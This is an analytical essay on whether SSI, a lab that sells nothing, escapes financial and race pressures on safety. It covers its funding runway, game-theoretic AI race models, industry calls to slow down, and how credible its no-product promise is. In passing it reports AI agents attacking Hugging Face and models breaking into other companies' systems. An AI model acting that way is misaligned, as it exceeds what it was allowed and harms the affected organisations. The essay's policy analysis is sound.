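SSI's ability to make investors wait depends on how long its money lasts. Its costs are secret, so the figures here are only illustrative. A lab with $5 billion that rents 100,000 chips around the clock at $2 an hour each would spend about $1.75 billion a year on rent, and its money would last 2.9 years. If it tripled its spending in the second year, the money would run out after 1.6 years.

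| What the lab rents | Yearly cost | How long $5 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips at $2 an hour | $1.75 billion | 2.9 years |
| 100,000 chips at $3 an hour | $2.63 billion | 1.9 years |
| 100,000 chips at $2, then 300,000 from the second year | $1.75 billion, then $5.26 billion | 1.6 years |
| 300,000 chips at $2 from the start | $5.26 billion | just under 1 year |

The table leaves out salaries, which matter less. Globes reports that SSI has more than 50 employees. If 50 employees cost $2 million a year each, salaries would add $100 million, about 6 per cent of the smallest chip bill.

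The lab can't wait until its last month to look for money. If it starts six months early, it has about 28 months to produce a convincing result in the steady case, but only 13 if it triples its spending. Suppose it then finds a fault in its training method and stops for six weeks, as long as the training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026. The rent for those weeks would be about $200 million if the pause came in the first year, or $600 million in the second. The lab could use some of its chips for safety tests during the pause, but it would be six weeks closer to asking for money with no more progress on its main project.

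A large investment therefore relieves the pressure at first, but the pressure returns sooner if the lab spends the money quickly. A lab that kept to 100,000 chips could ignore most investors for nearly three years. SSI has instead chosen to expand its compute tenfold, though its bill may rise less than tenfold because newer chips do more work for the money.

### Whether a shortage of money harms safety

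Labs without products do not yet publish enough detail about their finances or their safety records for anyone to compare the two. The nearest evidence comes from older industries, whose companies all have customers.

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose found that among 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, those with lower profits tended to have higher rates of accidents and of less serious incidents. The link was strongest among the smaller carriers. An airline that is losing money might put off replacing old equipment or spend less on training. But bad management could cause both low profits and accidents, so this correlation can't show how much of the harm comes from a shortage of money.

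Profit is a poor guide to financial strain at an AI lab. An airline without profits is usually in trouble, whereas SSI planned to have none and has billions of dollars from investors. Airlines also make enough flights for researchers to calculate meaningful accident rates, while AI labs have had few known accidents and have no agreed way of counting them. The comparison is still useful because airlines face safety inspectors, and passengers know when a plane has crashed. If money still affects safety despite that scrutiny, it could easily do so at a lab whose work hardly anyone outside can inspect.

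*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, by Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016), comes closer to the problem of a lab running out of cash. It examines injury rates at American companies, using several methods to separate the effect of money from other causes. Injuries were more common at companies with more debt. They also rose when a company's cash flow suddenly worsened and fell when it improved. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of rich and poor companies, because a sudden change in cash is less likely to reflect the managers' competence.

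Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with higher injury rates were worth substantially less. Poor safety may therefore lose owners money, but companies short of cash may still spend too little on safety. A founder's sincere wish to avoid accidents might not be enough to protect the safety budget either.

The comparison has limits. Companies know fairly well how to prevent a fall from a ladder, but nobody knows how much safer a given amount of alignment research makes a future model. An AI accident may also hurt outsiders, whom a lab's owners have less reason to protect than their own employees. The finding about debt can apply even to a lab that has sold shares instead of borrowing, if it has a long contract to rent chips. Such a contract works much like a debt, because the lab must pay whether or not its research succeeds.

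If Cohn and Wardlaw's results apply to AI, safety work should be best funded just after a lab raises money and most at risk just before it has to raise more. In that case, SSI's safety work would have been at little risk in the second half of 2026, and at greater risk once the larger chip bill had used up most of Nvidia's money. As soon as a round closes, a lab could set aside a year or two of pay and compute for its safety staff, in an account that its other researchers can't draw on. SSI has not disclosed whether it has done this.

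## Does the race reach labs that sell nothing?

A lab with years of funding may still hurry, because somebody else might build superintelligence first. Sutskever said in 2024 that SSI would stay out of the "competitive rat race". Selling nothing would keep it out if companies raced only to sell products, but the best-known mathematical model of an AI race doesn't include products.

### How a race makes teams careless

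*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

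A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, sets how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by dropping every precaution. That point hardly matters if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it could easily decide the race if they range from 0 to 0.5.

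Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs. When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, a follower that lets the leader win receives (1 − e) × s on average, where s is the leader's safety level. The follower could instead win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and would then receive almost s − Δ on average. It gains nothing by doing this if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

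For example, suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, the follower has 0.7, and enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.1, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would drop to 0.3, and the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. The follower would gain by doing so, because letting the leader win would be worth only 0.25 to it. But if the follower's capability were 0.4, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20 per cent.

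| Enmity | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 90% | 60% |

This example seems useful for showing why the leader takes risks. The follower never wins, but its closeness alone makes the leader careless. The figures are not forecasts, because no one can measure a real lab's enmity or put its safety on a scale from 0 to 1.

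The model does not include customers, prices or launch dates. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on it, describes capability as how quickly a firm could develop such an AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. Sales could affect the race by giving a firm more money, but a firm with the same money from investors would be just as tempted to cut precautions. A large prize for finishing first and some reluctance to let others have it are enough to create race pressure.

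SSI wants a large prize, but it is harder to say how much it would mind a rival winning it. If Sutskever would be almost as happy for Anthropic to build a safe superintelligence as to build it himself, his enmity is close to 0 and he has little reason to cut corners. SSI's investors would mind more, because their payoff is all-or-nothing and a rival's success could make their shares nearly worthless. In this model, giving up products would protect safety less than putting someone in charge who doesn't mind losing.

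### More rivals and more knowledge

Armstrong and his co-authors also compare races in which teams know different amounts about one another. The table applies their formulas with µ set to 2, so skill counts for more than risk-taking.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
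| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster is less likely when there is less enmity between teams. Adding teams usually raises the risk, because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

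The finding about the number of teams is awkward for SSI, because its founders responded to their worries about AI by starting another one. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to change the number of teams was to encourage mergers. A new lab far behind the others does little harm, since the leader reacts only to the team in second place. Most neolabs therefore probably do little harm for now, but SSI's founders hope to finish first.

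The three researchers were surprised to find that information can lead teams to take more risks. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it takes fewer risks. A leader that learns its rival is just behind cuts its precautions sharply. By this reasoning, SSI may make the race safer by hiding its progress.

But secrecy can also raise the risk. If µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams that know only their own capabilities have a 56 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 42 per cent if they also know each other's. The researchers add that secrecy can weaken the trust rivals need to agree to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

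SSI can study its rivals' products, but its rivals can learn very little about SSI's work. None of the three cases covers this situation. SSI may therefore know quite well how far behind or ahead it is, and cut its precautions accordingly, even if its rivals can't.

### When the best team can lose

A later model reverses the usual warning about information by changing one assumption. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck affect who wins. They model two countries rather than companies, and a number called decisiveness, m, sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1 in score, a country has a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6, and more than 99 per cent when m is 60.

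They found that the race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, this openness stops being safer when decisiveness (m) reaches about 6. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and those cuts improve the chance of winning only slightly, so even close rivals make fewer of them.

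Decisiveness is likely to be low when researchers are searching through many ideas for one that works, and high when they are improving an existing technology. SSI began by searching for ideas. At that stage, according to this model, it would have been safer for SSI and its rivals to know their positions in the race. Since then SSI has announced that it has research worth scaling up, and it is expanding its compute. If that means it has found its method, secrecy may now be safer. But in the model, races also usually become more dangerous as decisiveness rises, so SSI may be entering the more dangerous stage.

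Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with history. South Africa began developing nuclear weapons in secret in 1971 and built several without setting off a race, partly because its rivals didn't know how far it had got. The Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in 1957 did set off a race, and President Eisenhower sped up a delayed American satellite project. But secrecy made the missile race worse. American officials thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. They learned of their mistake in 1961, when they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4.

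These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, and governments behave differently from start-ups. Still, the missile race suggests how SSI could alarm its competitors without meaning to. Nvidia's investment has given those competitors a reason to take SSI's hidden work seriously, and they may imagine that the work is more impressive than it is.

There is also some evidence that people behave roughly as race models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they also responded to the opponent's earlier choices. The paper attributes this to the competition and not only to some people's taste for risk. The result shows that competition can push people towards risk, but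 not how strongly it would push Sutskever, who has far more at stake than a player in an experiment. It is relevant to SSI because the leaders of a lab with much less compute than its rivals may well believe they are behind.

### Competition for SSI's people

SSI's founders wrote in their founding statement, reproduced by Gruber (2024), that their plan would let them "scale in peace". But in the first half of 2025, Meta offered to buy the company. Sutskever told Patel that November that the offer came while SSI was raising money, and that he turned it down but Gross, then SSI's chief executive, in effect said yes. Gross left for Meta in the summer of 2025, and Sutskever took over his job. Sutskever said that nobody else had gone from SSI to Meta.

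His refusal is good evidence that he values SSI's independence. He could have made a lot of money by selling, and Meta would presumably have given him far more computing power. A sale would have reduced the number of teams, as Armstrong and his co-authors recommended, but it would have given SSI's research to a company with products and billions of users.

Gross's departure shows that other companies can still hire people away from a lab that isn't for sale. SSI had about 20 employees at the time, so each person who left reduced the staff by about 5 per cent and took some knowledge of its secret research with them. Nothing public suggests that losing Gross made SSI less careful. But a lab that wants to keep its researchers has to convince them that it is winning, and the best way to do that is to make fast progress.

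Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that no company wants to slow down first because every week it waits, its rivals may release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. SSI has no customers to lose, but it could lose investors and researchers. It may lose them more slowly, since its investors and staff joined knowing they would have to wait. Some researchers probably prefer SSI because they won't have to fix a chatbot before a launch, which makes them easier to keep than pay alone would suggest.

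Companies also react to each other's safety standards. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. The rule applies whether or not OpenAI is losing sales, so a lab without products could adopt it too.

### The calls to slow down together

If no lab can safely slow down alone, labs might slow down together. In the earlier example, two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 and an enmity of 0.5. Without an agreement, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the race is worth an average of 0.2 to the leader and 0.1 to the follower. If both promised total safety, the leader would still win and a disaster would be impossible. The race would then be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower, five times as much for each.

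But the follower could cheat. If the leader keeps its promise, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.9, and that win is worth almost 0.9 to it. A leader that expects this will cut its own precautions first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement whatever the other does. The example here is a little less bleak, because only the follower gains by cheating. But that makes small, secretive labs especially important to an agreement, since they have the most to gain by cheating and are the hardest to check.

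On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of that research. They did not ask anyone to stop work. According to Notebookcheck, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement.

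Sutskever signed it as chief executive of SSI. In a comment, he called the problem "real" and wrote that future AI would require unprecedented measures like those in the statement. He thought they would work only if countries adopted them internationally, and warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

The statement describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Sutskever did not exempt SSI, which is hard to reconcile with his claim two years earlier that the company would escape the race. He may have been thinking mainly of his rivals. Even so, he evidently accepts that competition between labs is dangerous enough to need government action, and he seems to doubt that one lab's good intentions will solve the problem.

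His signature does not commit SSI to anything, since the signatories who left comments did so in a personal capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, as Notebookcheck also reports, but SSI does not appear to have done so. Readers also can't tell from the list how much support the statement had among SSI's staff, because many people signed anonymously. When the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the day it appeared, 267 of its 1,134 names were hidden.

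John Schulman signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, which now sells Tinker. He wanted AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of the smaller company Inherent, signed too. Flapping Airplanes does not appear to have taken a position.

### Amodei's plan and the labs outside it

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive turned the general idea of a slowdown into a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He worried mainly that AI was speeding up its own development and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he argued, an extra year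 or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan begins with outside evaluators who would work inside each leading AI company with access similar to an employee's. They would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety promises. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

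The evaluators address the follower's temptation to cheat, because a company can keep a promise more safely if someone trustworthy is checking its rivals. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's call, and that Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. SSI appears not to have responded publicly, either then or when Amodei published a second essay on 30 November.

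The second essay called for laws on the internal use of AI models and for risk assessments before companies train advanced ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei also wanted independent safety tests and government power to block models that fail. He called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to his proposals. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half its lead. The leading labs are therefore uncomfortably close to the narrow-lead example, in which the leader feels it can take very few precautions.

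Critics attacked the plan from opposite sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies keep newcomers out. This could be a problem for SSI, which has only about 50 employees to deal with assessments and inspectors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought the proposals were too weak. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause while governments negotiate.

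If Lifland is right, no agreement among American labs would be enough, even one that included SSI. Le Pogam's objection matters more if a shorter delay would help, because governments could then be tempted to exempt small labs. An exempt lab could use the delay to catch up, which would give the leaders a reason to hurry again.

Labs without products might find it easier to cooperate. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep research on new DNA technologies from getting ahead of safety, and Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. SSI is somewhere between the two, because its researchers have no product to defend but its investors paid for a chance to own whatever the researchers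 discover.

SSI could take part while still selling nothing. Evaluators can inspect training runs and internal tests before there is any product, and they could tell SSI's rivals whether it was following the rules while keeping the details of its method secret. A company can also share a measure of its progress without revealing its methods. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has published how its basic models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has changed over time, and has suggested that such figures could help the industry control its pace. In the 2013 model, sharing these figures could make a close race more dangerous by showing the leader how small its lead was. Sharing them would be safer if the labs had already agreed to slow down and had let evaluators check that they were doing so.

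## Can a lab keep a promise to sell nothing?

Outside evaluators could check whether SSI was keeping an agreement with other labs. Nobody has a similar check on its promise to stay out of the market, and as far as outsiders know, SSI can drop that promise whenever it likes. Other research labs have started selling products after a few years, so SSI could plausibly do the same.

### Why a sensible promise can be hard to keep

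The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general difficulty in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once families live on the plain, the government will prefer building dams to letting the houses flood. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. The government may have been sincere when it made the announcement, but once the houses were there, keeping its word became the worse choice.

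A lab that promises to sell nothing can later find it profitable to break that promise. Suppose it hires 50 researchers who each accept $1 million a year less than a rival would pay, because the lab has promised that they will never have to work on a product. The promise saves the lab $50 million a year. Three years later, it could earn $400 million a year by selling an early model. Even if it then had to pay each researcher the extra $1 million, it would be $350 million a year better off, so it sells. Researchers who expect this will ask for full pay at the start, or for some proof that the lab can't easily break its promise.

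One way a lab could make its promise believable is to agree to a penalty for breaking it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling imagined a house buyer who wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. His promise to the seller is now a credible commitment, which is a promise others can believe because breaking it would be impossible or would hurt whoever made it. The imaginary lab would need a penalty of more than $350 million for every year of sales.

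### SSI's promise since 2024

Sutskever gave the strictest version of SSI's promise in one sentence of a June 2024 Bloomberg interview, when he said that the company would do nothing else before superintelligence. The founders' written statement on SSI's website was looser. It called superintelligence the company's "entire product roadmap" but did not rule out releasing something earlier, and it set no conditions or penalties.

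Within three months, Sutskever left open the possibility of releasing something before superintelligence. In Reuters' *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024), he repeated that safe superintelligence would come first. But when the reporters asked whether SSI would release AI as smart as a human before then, he said it was "quite difficult" to offer a definitive plan, because the world would have changed so much. He added that the decision might not be SSI's alone. Gross's timetable of "a couple of years", which Capital Brief also quotes, gives SSI another possible reason to release something before superintelligence. If superintelligence takes much longer than that, SSI can't both wait for it and reach the market on time.

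When Patel asked in November 2025 whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time, and because it could be valuable for people to see the most powerful AI at work before then.

SSI nevertheless described itself as having "one goal and one product" again in July 2026, in its joint announcement with NVIDIA. In early August, Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese account of the rumours. Later in August, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just been given access to the most important new model of the year, but he did not name its developer. Globes added that some experts believed SSI had already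 launched the model secretly and that people close to Sutskever were trying it.

None of this amounts to a launch. Baker may well have known SSI's plans, but his firm and Casado's both own shares in the company and would gain from excitement about it. Sutskever stayed silent. SSI had announced nothing by the end of August, and Singh, writing about neolabs in October, mentioned Thinking Machines' Tinker but no release by SSI. No outlet appears to have reported one since.

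So SSI seems to have kept its promise for more than two years. If Baker was right about the plan, it also missed a release date. That could be a good sign, since a lab with no customers can delay a release without losing business, but nobody outside SSI knows whether it held back for safety, found a technical fault or never had such a date.

Another of Sutskever's early statements was too vague to hold him to. In 2024 he told Reuters that he hoped SSI would be able to publish its safety work, "perhaps not all of it, but certainly some". Two years later it had published no research, 机器之心 reported. Sutskever hasn't broken his word, because he had said that publication would depend on "certain factors", but he never explained what they were.

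### Sutskever's reasons for changing the plan

Sutskever described his worry about long timelines as "pragmatic" and didn't elaborate. The obvious problem is money, because his forecast of 5 to 20 years is much longer than the period Gross had asked investors to support. This is close to what Kydland and Prescott would have predicted. SSI gave up very little revenue by making the promise in 2024, when it had nothing to sell. It will give up far more by keeping the promise in 2030 if it has a valuable model and no money left.

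His other reason has more to do with safety. He told Patel that over the previous year he had come to care more about releasing AI gradually, starting well before superintelligence. He thought that seeing an AI do something affects people in a way that reading an essay about powerful AI can't. Even most people who work on AI, in his view, can't really imagine what is coming, and he compared the difficulty to young people discussing what it is like to be old and frail.

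He predicted that once AI starts to feel powerful, the companies building it will become "much more paranoid", fierce competitors will work together on safety, and governments and the public will want to act. Patel also argued that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. He couldn't think of a field where designers had achieved as much just by thinking about safety.

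Much of what Sutskever predicted happened in 2026, although SSI had shown the public nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work after their models broke into other companies' systems, and their chief executives called for a slower pace. A demonstration by SSI may therefore be less valuable than it would have been in 2025, at least if its model resembles those of other labs.

A lab may not be able to keep such a promise. Globes reports experts' guesses that SSI has found a way for a model to update its own weights while it reads a document. Current models mostly keep new information only during a conversation. If the guesses are right, people could learn things from SSI's model that they couldn't learn from its rivals' products. But a model that keeps learning is also harder to vouch for, since its behavior may change after it passes its tests. Earlier attempts to train models while they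 were in use sometimes weakened their safety restraints. The experts think SSI has solved this too, though they have no published work to base this on.

### Breaking the promise or revising it

If SSI released a model next month, it would break the promise Sutskever made in 2024, at least on a plain reading of his words, which is how GZERO Media took them. Some people presumably took jobs or bought shares because they believed him.

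His "Maybe" to Patel is much better evidence of a change than his remark a few minutes later that even a straight-shot superintelligence would need a gradual release. Marketing AI Institute thought the later remark showed he had already "hedged on this promise". It doesn't seem to show that, because a company can release superintelligence in stages without having released anything before it.

On a kinder reading, the promise was a means to safety. If Sutskever now thinks that years of silence followed by a superintelligence would be more dangerous than a series of smaller releases, then in his view sticking to the plan would make the world less safe. He also discussed his doubts on a popular podcast roughly nine months before Baker mentioned a release date. That counts in his favour, because people who mean to break a promise don't usually discuss it publicly first.

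SSI might be able to release a fairly modest model and still claim to have kept its promise to the letter. Sutskever told Patel that a superintelligence need not know how to do every job at release. He pictured something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. SSI could release a model that learns on the job and call it the first stage of a safe superintelligence. It would be hard to prove SSI wrong, because it never wrote down what would count as one.

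Whether SSI charges for its model may be the best clue to its motives. If it showed people a powerful AI without selling them anything, for example by giving public demonstrations or lending the model to universities and government testers, and then published what went wrong, that would look like a change of plan for the sake of safety. Launching a paid service a few months before its money ran out would look much more like a response to the commercial pressure its founders said they had escaped. Charging wouldn't prove a commercial motive, though, because a small fee might only cover the cost of the chips, and a founder can want both to warn the world and to pay his staff.

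Outsiders shouldn't have to guess whether SSI has a good reason to set its promise aside. If SSI alone decides which reasons are good enough, the promise does little to stop it from selling products for a bad reason.

### What could bind a lab

A lab can make its promise to sell nothing more credible by giving someone the power to enforce it, or at least by making a breach easy to see. SSI may have done something like this privately, but the public record doesn't show a binding restriction on selling.

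| Way of binding the lab | Who could enforce it | What is known about SSI |
|---|---|---|
| A clause in the charter | Shareholders, in court | No account of SSI mentions one |
| Public benefit status | Shareholders with at least 2% of the shares | The press describes an ordinary for-profit company |
| Founder control | The founders | No account gives their voting rights |
| Contracts with investors | The investors | Neither side has published the terms |
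| Published conditions for a release | Nobody, but outsiders could see a breach | It has published none |

McKay's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Launches Safe Superintelligence Inc* reports that SSI was incorporated in Delaware on 6 June 2024. Delaware keeps charters on public file, so anyone could order a copy of SSI's and look for a ban on early sales. The directors and the holders of a majority of the shares could normally remove such a ban by amending the charter. A lab could make removal harder by giving a university or a charity one special share with a veto over such amendments.

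Delaware also allows a company to become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. The status gives directors a defence if they turn down money, but it doesn't stop the company from selling products, as Anthropic, which has the status, does. Capital Brief calls SSI a traditional for-profit business, which suggests it lacks the status, though reporters may use such phrases loosely. Even if SSI had it, Greenoaks could not have sued alone to enforce the directors' duty, because its stake was below 2 per cent.

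Founder control protects a lab from impatient investors, and Sutskever's refusal to sell SSI to Meta suggests that he has a lot of influence, whatever his formal voting power. But founder control doesn't stop Sutskever himself from abandoning the promise, and he publicly expressed doubts about SSI's plan in 2025.

Contracts fail in a different way, because the two sides can always agree to cancel them. SSI's investors could have agreed not to ask for a product for eight years, say, which would help if they grew restless while the founders wanted to wait. But if the lab were short of cash and the investors wanted a return, both would be happy to cancel. A contract with an outsider who doesn't profit from a launch would be harder to cancel. If the imaginary lab with 50 researchers had agreed to pay a charity $1 billion for launching early, it would need almost three years of sales to earn the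 money back.

Publishing conditions for an early release would be easier than any of this. SSI could state what would justify the release, who would test the model and whether customers would pay. Some of these conditions are hard to write. Sutskever told Reuters in 2024 that nobody yet had definitive answers about how to test a very powerful AI, and that SSI would have to work them out. But SSI needs no new science to promise that an independent tester will see the model before it is released.

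For now, SSI's reputation with its staff may be a stronger reason to keep the promise than any document. It advertised for people who would focus on superintelligence "and nothing else", and some of them might resign if it asked them to maintain a chatbot. Others might welcome a launch, since their shares would probably rise. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when its board dismissed Sam Altman, who had built up its business.

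### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published conditions for pausing its work rather than for selling products. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, it promised in September 2023 to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

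Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful company stopped by itself, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that it made little sense to make commitments alone while rivals raced ahead.

Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, called the change understandable but was uneasy about it. The old policy had fixed thresholds at which Anthropic would have to stop. Without them, he feared, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Another problem is that Anthropic has now excused itself from pausing when the race is close. In the racing model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a leader takes the most risk when its lead is narrow.

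Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but it already had several strong competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. By 2026 the pledge had become more expensive to keep, because Anthropic's models were far more capable and much more money depended on them. If SSI sold a model early, it could likewise argue that holding back alone would achieve little, and it might be equally sincere.

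SSI's promise is in one way harder to keep than Anthropic's was, because SSI gives up revenue every month, while Anthropic had to stop only if its safeguards fell behind. But SSI's promise is much easier to check. Anyone can see whether a company has started taking customers, whereas Anthropic largely judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate. Because Anthropic published its policy, critics could at least compare the old wording with the new and see what the company had given up.

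Anthropic can still slow down without the pledge. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training" (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*, 2026). Two months later he nevertheless delayed the early training of Anthropic's next model by six weeks. But the delay was voluntary, so nobody could have relied on it in advance, and a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do next time.

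Kydland and Prescott suggested letting a government change its rules but having the new ones take effect only after two years, which would keep some freedom without making promises worthless. A lab could similarly promise a year's notice before it sells anything, and give an outsider the right to enforce that promise. It could then change course for a good reason, but it couldn't launch a product to get out of a sudden cash shortage, because the income would arrive too late. If Sutskever had given such notice when he spoke to Patel in November 2025, SSI would have been free to sell a model a year later, and independent testers would have had that year to examine it.

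## What happened to research labs that later sold products

OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab all began as research labs with nothing to sell. OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines now have customers of their own, and DeepMind builds AI models for the products of its owner, Google. Of the four, OpenAI came closest to making SSI's promise, and Sutskever helped write OpenAI's version.

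### OpenAI as a charity

In December 2015, Sutskever and Greg Brockman announced OpenAI, a nonprofit lab that would try to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). It would encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. SSI's founders later made a similar case for freedom from commercial pressure, but didn't promise the same openness.

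The announcement on OpenAI's website no longer includes the word "safely". In December 2015, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) both quoted it as saying that OpenAI wanted to spread AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". It isn't clear who removed the word or why. The word limited how widely OpenAI would share its AI, so its absence is weak evidence about the lab's attitude to safety in general.

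OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in donations and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk wanted a bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't, according to an email OpenAI (2024) published after he sued the company. By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, about a seventh of the announced sum.

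In early 2017 OpenAI's founders tried to calculate how much compute human-level AI might need, and concluded that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026, Altman testified that this had become clear to them when OpenAI's software beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 (The Mendocino Voice). Sutskever told the court that a computer on the scale of the human brain would cost "a lot of dollars". He said they had had some "reasonable success" seeking donations (WIRED, *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*). The founders considered many ways of raising money, including a cryptocurrency (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026).

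By autumn 2017, OpenAI's leaders had agreed to create a for-profit company but not on who would run it. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. He held back his donations during the argument, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, paid for salaries. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes one plan under which Musk would have chosen four of twelve directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever one each. Musk testified that he expected his majority stake to shrink quickly.

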